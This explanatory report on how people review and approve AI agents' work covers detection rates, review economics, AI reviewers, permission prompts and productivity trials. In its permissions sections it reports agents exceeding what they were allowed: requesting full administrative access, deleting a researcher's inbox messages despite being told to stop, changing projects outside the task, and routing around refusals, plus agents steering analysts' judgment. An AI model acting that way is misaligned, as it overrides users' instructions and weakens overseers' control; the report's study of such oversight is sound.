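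Correcting the agent's steps worked somewhat better. In one task, the plan was sound but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that contradicted the instructions. About 5% of participants who couldn't control the steps got the right result, compared with just over 20% of those who could. In the study by He and colleagues, participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, so they had little reason to study the plans as closely as someone booking their own flight would.

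### When checking seems not to be worth it

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) gives evidence for Huang and colleagues' assumption that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose. In its experiments, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they could earn a larger bonus for correct work. They accepted more when the AI's explanation was hard to understand, because using it to check the answer took more effort.

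How much checking is worthwhile depends on how long errors take to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best amount for a reviewer who knows the agent's error rate and counts the full cost of a missed error. There is an error rate below which checking costs more than it saves:

threshold = time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with the consequences if it slips through. The threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If fewer drafts than that contain an error, the reviewer should not check them. If more do, the reviewer should keep looking until the chance that an error remains has fallen to 0.85%, and then stop:

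checking time = time to find an error × ln(error rate / threshold)

This means about 12 minutes of checking per draft for an agent that gets 10% of drafts wrong, and less than a minute for one that gets 1% wrong. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review. The better agent saves about 11 minutes per draft, but the finished work is no more accurate because the reviewer checks less.

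If errors took half as long to find, though, the threshold would fall to about 0.42%, and half as many errors would remain. Making errors easier to find therefore improves the finished work, while making the agent more accurate may not. The calculation assumes at most one important error per draft and a steady chance of finding it. Nobody has tested these predictions on people.

### Showing where a figure came from

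The most direct way to shorten the search for errors is to put the evidence beside the result, for example by showing the invoice line that an amount came from. The results of Vasconcelos et al. suggest that how the evidence is presented matters. A link to the relevant clause makes checking easier than a link to a 40-page contract, which reviewers may not open.

The PISTA study gives little evidence that this makes finished work more accurate, and most of its participants never used the display of formulas. People may need to see the source without asking for it.

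A source link also can't point to a document the agent never used. The row for 7,450 euros would link to a real invoice for 7,450 euros, which might make the accountant more confident in the wrong amount. The software could expose the omission by listing every document from that supplier next to the amount and marking the ones the agent didn't use, including the credit note.

### Marking the uncertain parts

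Software can highlight the parts of a draft that are most likely to be wrong, but this works only if the highlighted parts contain the errors. An agent's stated confidence is an unreliable basis for choosing what to highlight, as Rabanser and colleagues found on research tasks.

Helena Vasconcelos also led a 2023 test in which 30 programmers used AI-generated code with different kinds of highlighting. Highlighting the words the model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting. Programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights instead marked the parts that a separate model predicted they would edit.

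A company can often use simple rules to direct reviewers' attention, such as marking any payment that differs from last month's by more than a fifth, or any supplier with an unused document. Reviewers will probably look less closely at unmarked rows, so the company should also have them check some of those.

### Working out the answer first

Reviewers can avoid anchoring by reaching their own answer before they see the agent's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Participants had to answer first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

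A company that chooses review software by asking employees what they like may therefore choose the wrong one. The doctors in the message simulation were very satisfied with drafts whose errors they mostly missed.

Committing to an answer before seeing the agent's takes a lot of time, and an accountant who did it for all 80 rows would be doing the agent's job by hand. It makes more sense for a few important decisions. The accountant could work out the amounts for the five largest payments before opening the sheet, or the doctor could note whether a patient needs urgent care before reading the draft reply.

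Software can do the second calculation for figures, but it has to use separate inputs as well as do its own arithmetic. A program that reads the same invoice will also get 7,450, whereas the supplier's monthly statement of account would show a balance of 6,250. The accountant would then need to examine only the rows where the two amounts differ. If the supplier's statement also omitted the credit note, the amounts would match and the error would go undetected.

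### A second AI as reviewer

Another AI model can review every output for very little money. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting something important, and had eleven AI systems review the papers. The best, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors at about $0.30 per paper, and the worst caught 30.

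Different systems caught different errors, and together they found 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so a company that wants a second AI review should use a different model. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. An AI reviewer given only the payment sheet would have the same difficulty with the credit note, so it needs the supplier's documents and an explicit instruction to look for anything missing.

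A reviewer could catch every error by flagging everything, but its comments would be useless. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments on other matters were right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did check for false alarms from an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the system's 316 flags, or 83%. When the researchers deliberately inserted 90 mistakes, the system found 60% of them. That would be a useful addition to a human check, but a person would still have to find the other 40%.

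AI reviewers can also rely too much on the agent they are checking. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs with nine figures each, and let it look up the figures one at a time in the companies' filings. The instructions gave it a cost for each lookup and a much higher cost for each missed error. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions stated this rate correctly, the reviewer caught every wrong figure. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up no figures for 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with an error.

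Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong. The reviewer failed to correct the error only when it didn't look up a line that exposed it. Companies can avoid this problem by leaving claims about the agent's reliability out of the reviewer's instructions. When Sonnet received no such claims, it looked up every figure in all 20 drafts it reviewed.

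### Choosing which outputs to check

Reviewers often have time to check only some of the agent's outputs. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which ones. This is difficult because nobody knows whether an output needs an edit until an editor, who can be a person or a stronger AI system, has spent time looking at it.

A selection method can go wrong in two ways:

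- A Type I error is a wasted check, in which the editor looks at an output that needs no change. The Type I error rate is the share of checked outputs that were already right.
- A Type II error is a missed edit, in which the method skips an output that needed a change. The Type II error rate is the share of skipped outputs that were wrong.

The researchers look for the method with the lowest Type II rate that stays within a limit on the Type I rate and within the time available. They prove that the best rule has a simple form, which is to check an output if

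chance that it needs an edit > a + b × cost of checking it

The number a sets how selective the method is overall. The number b is zero if reviewers have enough time to check every output above a. It rises as time gets scarcer, so a long document has to be more suspicious than a short one to be checked.

Nobody knows the true chance that an output needs an edit, so their procedure, called EDIT, estimates it and learns as it goes:

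1. A batch of outputs arrives, and EDIT gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to need an edit.
2. EDIT sends the outputs that pass the rule to the editor, up to the limit on time.
3. The editor confirms or corrects each one.
4. EDIT raises a if too many checks were wasted and lowers it if few were. It also adjusts the scores to fit what the editor found.

The procedure always stays within the time limit. It also keeps the average Type I rate within the chosen limit plus a margin. This margin shrinks as more batches arrive, and was 4.4 percentage points after the 250 batches in the experiments. The procedure has no such guarantee for missed edits, because it gets no information about errors in the outputs it skipped.

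Mirrokni and colleagues tested EDIT on answers by Llama 3.3, an older open model, to questions from four sets with known answers. They simulated the editor by comparing Llama's answers with the known ones. Each batch had ten answers, and the editor could check up to five. The main version of EDIT scored the answers with a very small language model. The researchers compared this version with asking Llama to pick the answers most worth checking.

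The two methods checked different numbers of answers, so comparing only the share of errors each one found would be unfair. The table also gives the share of answers checked, calculated from the published results. Checking answers at random would find a share of the errors about equal to the share of answers checked.

| Question set | Answers that were wrong | EDIT checked | EDIT found | Llama checked | Llama found |
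|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 26% | 44% | 78% of errors | 38% | 62% of errors |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47% | 50% | 70% of errors | 24% | 24% of errors |
| PopQA (facts) | 56% | 31% | 41% of errors | 17% | 22% of errors |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 46% | 50% | 64% of errors | 31% | 31% of errors |

EDIT found between 1.3 and 1.8 times as many errors as the same number of random checks would have. Llama did about as well per check on mathematics and facts, but its choices on the other two sets were no better than random. Asking a model which of its answers look doubtful is therefore a risky way to allocate a reviewer's time, at least with a model of that generation.

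A company that uses this method for quality control should drop its limit on checks that only confirm a right answer, and use all the review time it has. Mirrokni and colleagues set the limit because they want corrections that can help train future models. When few outputs are wrong, almost every check will confirm a right answer, so a strict limit would stop most of the checking.

### 1,000 outputs and time to check 200

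Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a month, 5% of them contain an error, and the reviewer has time to check 200. There are 50 errors to find.

A random sample of 200 outputs will contain about 10 of the 50 errors. If a scoring method selects the 200 outputs instead, they would contain about 18 errors with a method as good as EDIT was on mathematics, 30 with one that did three times as well as chance, and all 50 with a perfect one. The number of these errors the reviewer finds depends on the detection rate, and the table compares the accountant's 80% with the doctors' 33%.

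| How the company picks the 200 | Errors among them | Found at 80% detection | Found at 33% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Riskiest first, 1.8 times as good as chance | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| Riskiest first, 3 times as good as chance | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Riskiest first, perfect score | 50 | 40 | 17 |

A careful reviewer checking a random sample finds more errors than a careless one checking a sample chosen by the first scoring method. The gains from better selection and better detection multiply, so a company that buys a risk score but doesn't help reviewers find errors gets less than half the benefit of doing both.

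Even with the score that is three times as good as chance, 170 of the 200 checked outputs are fine, a Type I rate of 85%. Of the 800 skipped outputs, 20 contain errors, a Type II rate of 2.5%, compared with 5% under random checking. Nobody has shown that a score can do this well when errors are rare. In the experiments, between 26% and 56% of the answers were wrong, which gave EDIT many more errors to learn from than a 5% error rate would.

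The riskiest outputs are also not always the most important ones. A better order ranks each output by the loss that a minute of checking is likely to prevent:

priority = chance of an error × loss if nobody finds it × detection rate / minutes to check

Suppose an accountant has two payments to review that take equally long to check, and an error in either would lose the whole amount. A payment of 50,000 euros with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 500 euros. One of 200 euros with a 10% chance has an expected loss of 20 euros, so the accountant should check the larger payment first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

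The company should still set aside perhaps 40 of the 200 checks for outputs picked at random from those the score would skip. Reviewers will usually find slightly fewer errors that month as a result. But a score trained only on the outputs it selects can keep missing the same kind of error. If it rates every payment to a long-standing supplier as safe, for example, only a random check could find the credit note.

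## Choosing which actions a person approves

The accountant has to allow or stop a payment before the agent sends it, because nobody can edit it afterwards. Asking the accountant to approve every action would soon cause approval fatigue, since preparing and paying one month's sheet might take hundreds of actions. The company therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval.

### Four groups of actions

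A company can sort an agent's actions into four groups, starting with those that need the least control.

| Who decides | Suitable actions | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Those the company can fully undo | Reading invoices, filling in a draft sheet with saved versions |
| A rule or automated check | Those that software can judge | Sending a payment that exactly matches the approved sheet |
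| A person | Those that are hard to undo and need judgment | Releasing the month's payments, changing a supplier's bank account |
| Nobody, because the agent may never do it | Those that could do great damage and that the job never requires | Deleting the accounts, raising its own payment limit |

The agent should act without approval only where the software can restore everything the action changed. Reading a file changes nothing, but nobody can take back a private document once the agent sends it to an outside service. Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer from which it can't affect anything else, can make more actions safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

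An automated check can be a fixed rule, such as a payment limit, or an AI model that judges each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used such a model by default on individual and team plans since August 2026, in a setting called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the model looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The check blocked the action because the role gave more access than the person had requested. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

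A ban has to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop. Using an AI model to enforce a ban is also unreliable, because the model may not recognize what a tool does. When Yan simulated bans on different kinds of action, the model that sorted the tools failed to block 14% of those it should have. Withholding the ability altogether is safer, for example by giving the payment agent a bank login that can't add new recipients.

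### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in the figures Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% in those from August. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. A plan is easier to judge than a single technical command because users can compare it with what they wanted. But they may reject a plan just to refine it, so the 39% doesn't show that they rejected the right ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted nearly all the flawed plans.

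Many people turn the permission prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that requires a prompt for every action may therefore end up with no approvals at all.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 to find out how they handle permission prompts. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

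### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how often people catch a harmful request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the command in one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

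Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's check stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the full comparison:

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
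|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check let through 116 commands, and testers stopped only six of them. Using the check and the testers together would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who clicks through every prompt therefore adds very little to the check.

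These results may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have got a perfect result.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference only weakly supports the experiment's result, because people may have chosen manual approval for their riskier work.

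Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though testers caught so few dangerous commands. Examining one important change a day is different from answering a fiftieth routine prompt, but the experiment did not test whether people do better when prompts are rare and important. The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that they might, though even 17% is low.

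### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

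Anthropic argues from this that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The tester study, published six months later, supports the claim about approvals. The claim about intervention is harder to establish. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and the data don't show whether they stop dangerous actions or only annoying ones. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

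Interrupting an agent works only while its action is still in progress. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a file, but a bank transfer may finish before the accountant has read the notice about it.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review each one beforehand. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person who had to approve only those would see one prompt for every 125 actions. However, Claude classified the actions one at a time, and nearly half of them were in software engineering. An agent that sends payments or messages all day would produce far more prompts.

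### Rules that users write themselves

Another way to reduce prompts is to have users decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, or actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

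Yan compared three ways of choosing which actions a person approves. Some participants approved or denied every action. Others used automatic review, in which an AI model had allowed eight of the actions and left the other ten to the user. The rest wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

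| Average result | Approving every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. The difference from approving every action was statistically significant, but the difference from automatic review was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the required work under all three arrangements (94.1% when people approved every action and 96.9% with automatic review). Writing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but the 13 seconds it saved could be due to chance. Yan expects rules to save more time over a longer period because people write them only once.

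Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group led to a prompt, and users approved 133 of those 199. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 through.

People who had written rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw, while those who decided on every action approved only 40%. The reason isn't clear. The rule-writers may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. Part of the gap arises because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so only more permissive people answered them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-writers also blocked less overreach overall. Some of them also joined later, without random assignment.

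Automatic review had a different weakness, because it still depended on users making good decisions. The AI model correctly passed all seven overreach actions to users, who then approved 46% of them.

Overreach in this experiment was not always harmful. Everyone in the rule-writing group who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, and many people would welcome it. No real money or files were at risk. Still, a company shouldn't rely on "ask" rules to keep an agent within its task. It would do better to use "allow" or "never" for clear cases and keep "ask" for actions that depend on the circumstances.

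### What practitioners allow and refuse

In their October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues found that 98% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82% were more willing to grant requests when the agent worked in an isolated environment. They were less willing to let an agent delete files (69%). More than half would never grant access to sensitive data (62%), email or other personal information (59%), or full administrative rights (56%).

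These answers show that a company needs to sort actions by the data involved as well as by whether the agent reads or writes it. Reading a price list and reading the payroll are both read-only actions, but most of these practitioners would never let an agent see sensitive data.

Permissions can also be broader than the task requires. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The payment agent would have the same freedom if its permission were just "may send payments from this account". A permission tied to the approved sheet would cover only those 80 payments.

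Refusals can be unclear too. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people refuse either a single action or a whole approach. If the accountant tells the agent not to open the payroll file, it may look for salaries in another document. An instruction not to use salary data would rule that out as well, if the software enforces it.

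The researchers also warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. A person may have clicked "allow" 20 times because they were tired or had a deadline. A tool that learns from those clicks would keep allowing actions that the person approved without paying attention.

### How many actions to review

Between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, there may be a share of actions that costs the least to review. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of this choice:

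cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

- a is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, from 0 to 1.
- c is the cost of reviewing one action.
- h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, before errors spread. If one action in 1,000 goes wrong and costs 1,000 euros, h is 1 euro.
- β measures how far errors spread when unreviewed actions build on each other. If β is 0, they don't spread. If β is 1, the harm per action doubles when nobody reviews anything.

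Leaving one more action unreviewed saves c but adds h × (1 + 2βa) in expected harm. The total cost is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives the best unreviewed share:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

Suppose the agent takes 80 actions, a review costs 2 euros, the expected harm per unreviewed action is 1 euro and β is 1. Then a* = (2 − 1) / (2 × 1 × 1) = 0.5, so a person should review half the actions. That costs 80 euros in reviews and 60 euros in expected harm, for a total of 140 euros. The total would be 160 euros if the person reviewed all 80 actions or none of them.

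If the harm per action is at least as large as the review cost, the formula gives zero or less, and the company should review everything. If the result is above 1, it should review nothing. How much to review depends heavily on β. In the example, the company would review nothing if β were 0.5 and three-quarters of the actions if β were 2.

Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual, and nobody has measured h or β for a working agent. A company can still use it to think about groups of actions, as they recommend. Opening invoices and changing bank accounts should have separate review shares, because a single average would lead to too much checking of invoices and too little of bank account changes. They also note that the law may require a person to review some decisions regardless of the formula's result, and that reviewers may not have time for the number of reviews the formula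 gives.

The model counts no harm from reviewed actions, as if reviewers caught every error. A rough correction is to multiply the harm by the detection rate. Ignoring the spread of errors, a review pays for itself only if:

detection rate × h > c

A 2-euro review by someone who catches 80% of errors is worthwhile once the expected harm exceeds 2.50 euros per action. At the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold is about 15 euros, and at the 5% they managed late in a session, it is 40 euros. Clicking a prompt costs much less than 2 euros, but a review that finds almost nothing is still hard to justify, and the company may wrongly believe that it is protected.

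### Fewer and larger decisions

If an agent asked an accountant to approve 80 payments one at a time, the accountant would learn to click without reading. A single request for the whole batch lets them stop and think, especially if it lists exceptions such as new suppliers and changed bank accounts. The software can then check that each payment matches what the accountant approved. If the agent changes an amount afterwards, the approval should no longer apply to that payment.

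A careless click can also do more damage when the decision is larger. The company can limit this damage by requiring separate approval for exceptions and capping the total. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with a limit of 50,000 rupees per order that places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. The per-order limit doesn't prevent such a loss, but a daily limit on total spending would reduce it.

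### Showing what will happen

An accountant who is asked only whether an agent may run a file called "payments_final" has almost no basis for a decision. A useful prompt would show that 80 suppliers will receive 412,300 euros in total, that two of them have new bank accounts, and that nobody can cancel the transfers after 4 p.m. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be reversed, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be.

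Every prompt in Yan's experiment described the action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount involved, but people still approved between 40% and 67% of the overreach they saw. A clear description of an action doesn't tell the user whether it belongs to the task. The prompt could show this by placing the request next to the user's original instruction, or by marking actions that the instruction doesn't mention.

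### Staging and undo

Staging lets the agent prepare an irreversible action but delays the final step that makes it take effect. The agent could enter the payments at the bank with the next day's date, so the accountant can cancel any of them until then. An email can wait ten minutes before it is sent, and a deleted file can stay in a trash folder for a month. During the wait, a person can correct the action almost as easily as a draft.

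A company that delays an agent's actions to catch errors should base the delay on how long errors usually take to surface. For example, if suppliers' statements arrive every Friday, holding payments for one day will rarely reveal a missing credit note, but holding them until the following Monday might. Delays won't work for urgent actions, and a supplier who needs the money may object.

When deciding which actions need approval, the company should treat an action as reversible only if it can undo it without anyone else's cooperation. A payment that a supplier might return therefore counts as irreversible, as does an email that a second email could correct.

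The same command can be reversible on one occasion and destructive on another. Before Claude Code runs a command that could discard a programmer's work, the automated check looks for unsaved changes. A payment system could similarly confirm that a recent backup exists before letting an agent change supplier records.

### Information that doesn't come from the agent

A person who knows only what the agent tells them is not an independent check on it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. They had to decide whether a fictional farm advice program should continue, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the study. The analysts made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. For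 each choice, the researchers had randomly assigned each agent an option to favor and told it to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case changed their minds 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Just over half of those who answered the final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's.

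Since both options were reasonable, the experiment doesn't show that the agents led people into errors. The researchers had also set the agents up to take sides, which an ordinary agent might do less consistently. Buçinca and colleagues found that deciding before seeing the agent's answer can reduce overreliance, but the results here suggest that this may not be enough if the agent can then argue its case.

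An approval screen should therefore take its facts from sources other than the agent's description where it can. The software can read the amount and account number from the payment instruction itself, and get last month's figures from the accounting system. The screen should also show the supplier's statement of account, which could reveal the overlooked credit note.

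## Measuring whether human editing pays off

Patwardhan and colleagues used a formula to project savings from GDPval, and a company that sets up the same arrangement may not get those savings. To find out, it has to measure how much effort people spend on a task from start to finish and how many errors remain in the result.

### Five measures and how each can mislead

| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
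|---|---|---|
| Total time, including review | Time each task from the first look until the result goes out | It also falls when reviewers stop checking |
| Share accepted unchanged | Count the drafts that go out without an edit | An unedited draft may be good or unread |
| Amount edited | Compare the draft with the final version | Many edits are matters of taste, and a heavily edited draft can still be wrong |
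| Errors found later | Count refunds, complaints and corrections | It leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported |
| Planted errors caught | Put known errors into drafts and see which ones reviewers fix | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Most software can record how many drafts go out unedited, but this number is as ambiguous as a high approval rate for permission prompts. It would include the faulty messages that doctors sent unchanged. An average can also hide a few people who never edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited AI drafts of their notes. Four left the drafts virtually untouched, while 28 edited them so heavily that they were probably restructuring them.

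A high edit rate means little without a human baseline. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors reviewed messages to patients from simulated consultations. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit 55% of the AI's messages, compared with 58% of those written by doctors and 45% of those written by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

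An AI draft that needs few edits can still take a lot of work to review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in AI drafts for 24 cases, but reported no significant time saving. They were responsible for the reports, so they also had to verify the text they left unchanged.

Errors that come to light later are real but a skewed sample. A supplier owed 6,250 euros will complain if it receives 5,000, but may not if it receives 7,450. A company that counts complaints would therefore conclude that its agent mostly underpays.

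### What translators know about editing effort

Translators have corrected machine translations for decades, a job known as post-editing. Researchers distinguish three kinds of post-editing effort, which *Time Is Effort* (2025) lists as technical (the changes the editor makes), temporal (the time they take) and cognitive (the thinking they require). Software can log the first two directly. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) describes using pauses between keystrokes to estimate cognitive effort, since long pauses tend to occur at passages that need more thought.

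The usual measure of technical effort is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER:

HTER = fewest edits that turn the draft into the corrected version / words in the corrected version

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. Suppose the payment agent drafts a 100-word email telling the supplier to expect 7,450 euros. An accountant who rewords the greeting and the closing might make 15 edits, for an HTER of 0.15. An accountant who changes only the amount makes one edit, for an HTER of 0.01, even though that was the edit that mattered and it required searching the supplier's documents.

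The HTER score also depends on who does the editing. When translators and language-technology experts corrected the same machine translations for *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), the experts' average HTER was more than ten points higher than the translators'. People also edit good human work. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters corrected human and machine translations without knowing which was which. From German into Italian, they changed more of the human segments than of the machine segments, though the difference could be due to chance.

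Post-editing machine translations usually saves time. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) reports that it cut translation time by 63% and keystrokes by 59%, with similar quality. The translators paused less often, but their average pause was 12% longer. In *DivEMT* (2022), 18 professionals translated from English into six languages. Post-editing was consistently faster than translating from scratch, but the speedup varied widely with the language and the translation system.

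A machine translation can be so poor that reading it, deciding what to keep and repairing the rest takes longer than translating from scratch. In trials at the European Commission's translation service, post-editing was unproductive for the language pairs that the machine handled least well. A company should expect the benefit of editing an agent's work to vary in the same way, and measure it separately for each type of task.

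A test of whether editing pays off should also compare each person's work with and without the agent. In *QE4PE* (2025), a study of software that highlights likely translation errors, differences between individual translators predicted editing speed better than the type of highlighting did. If one team works with the agent and another without, a few fast workers on either team can determine the result.

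### Developers who felt faster

In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on their own projects, which they had known for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long they would take. The researchers then decided at random, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

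Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The participants' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. A company that surveys its staff about time saved could therefore get a confident answer with the wrong sign, such as a reported saving when AI actually slowed the work.

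The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and often spent time reviewing and testing code before rejecting it. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% often made major changes. On the recorded tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes, less than the 19-minute delay. Writing instructions and waiting for the AI also took time. AI was probably less useful to the developers because they knew their projects well, and there was moderate evidence that it slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they knew best.

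These results come from tools that are now well over a year old. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, for a follow-up and began collecting data in August 2025.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

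Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero, and METR regards the data as unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely understated the benefit. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

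A company that wants a fair comparison should therefore list the tasks before anyone knows which ones will go to the agent, assign them at random, and record how many people drop out of each group. It may also have to run the trial early, before its staff become unwilling to work without the agent.

Surveys are much easier to run and give much larger numbers. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gain in value of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed.

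### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

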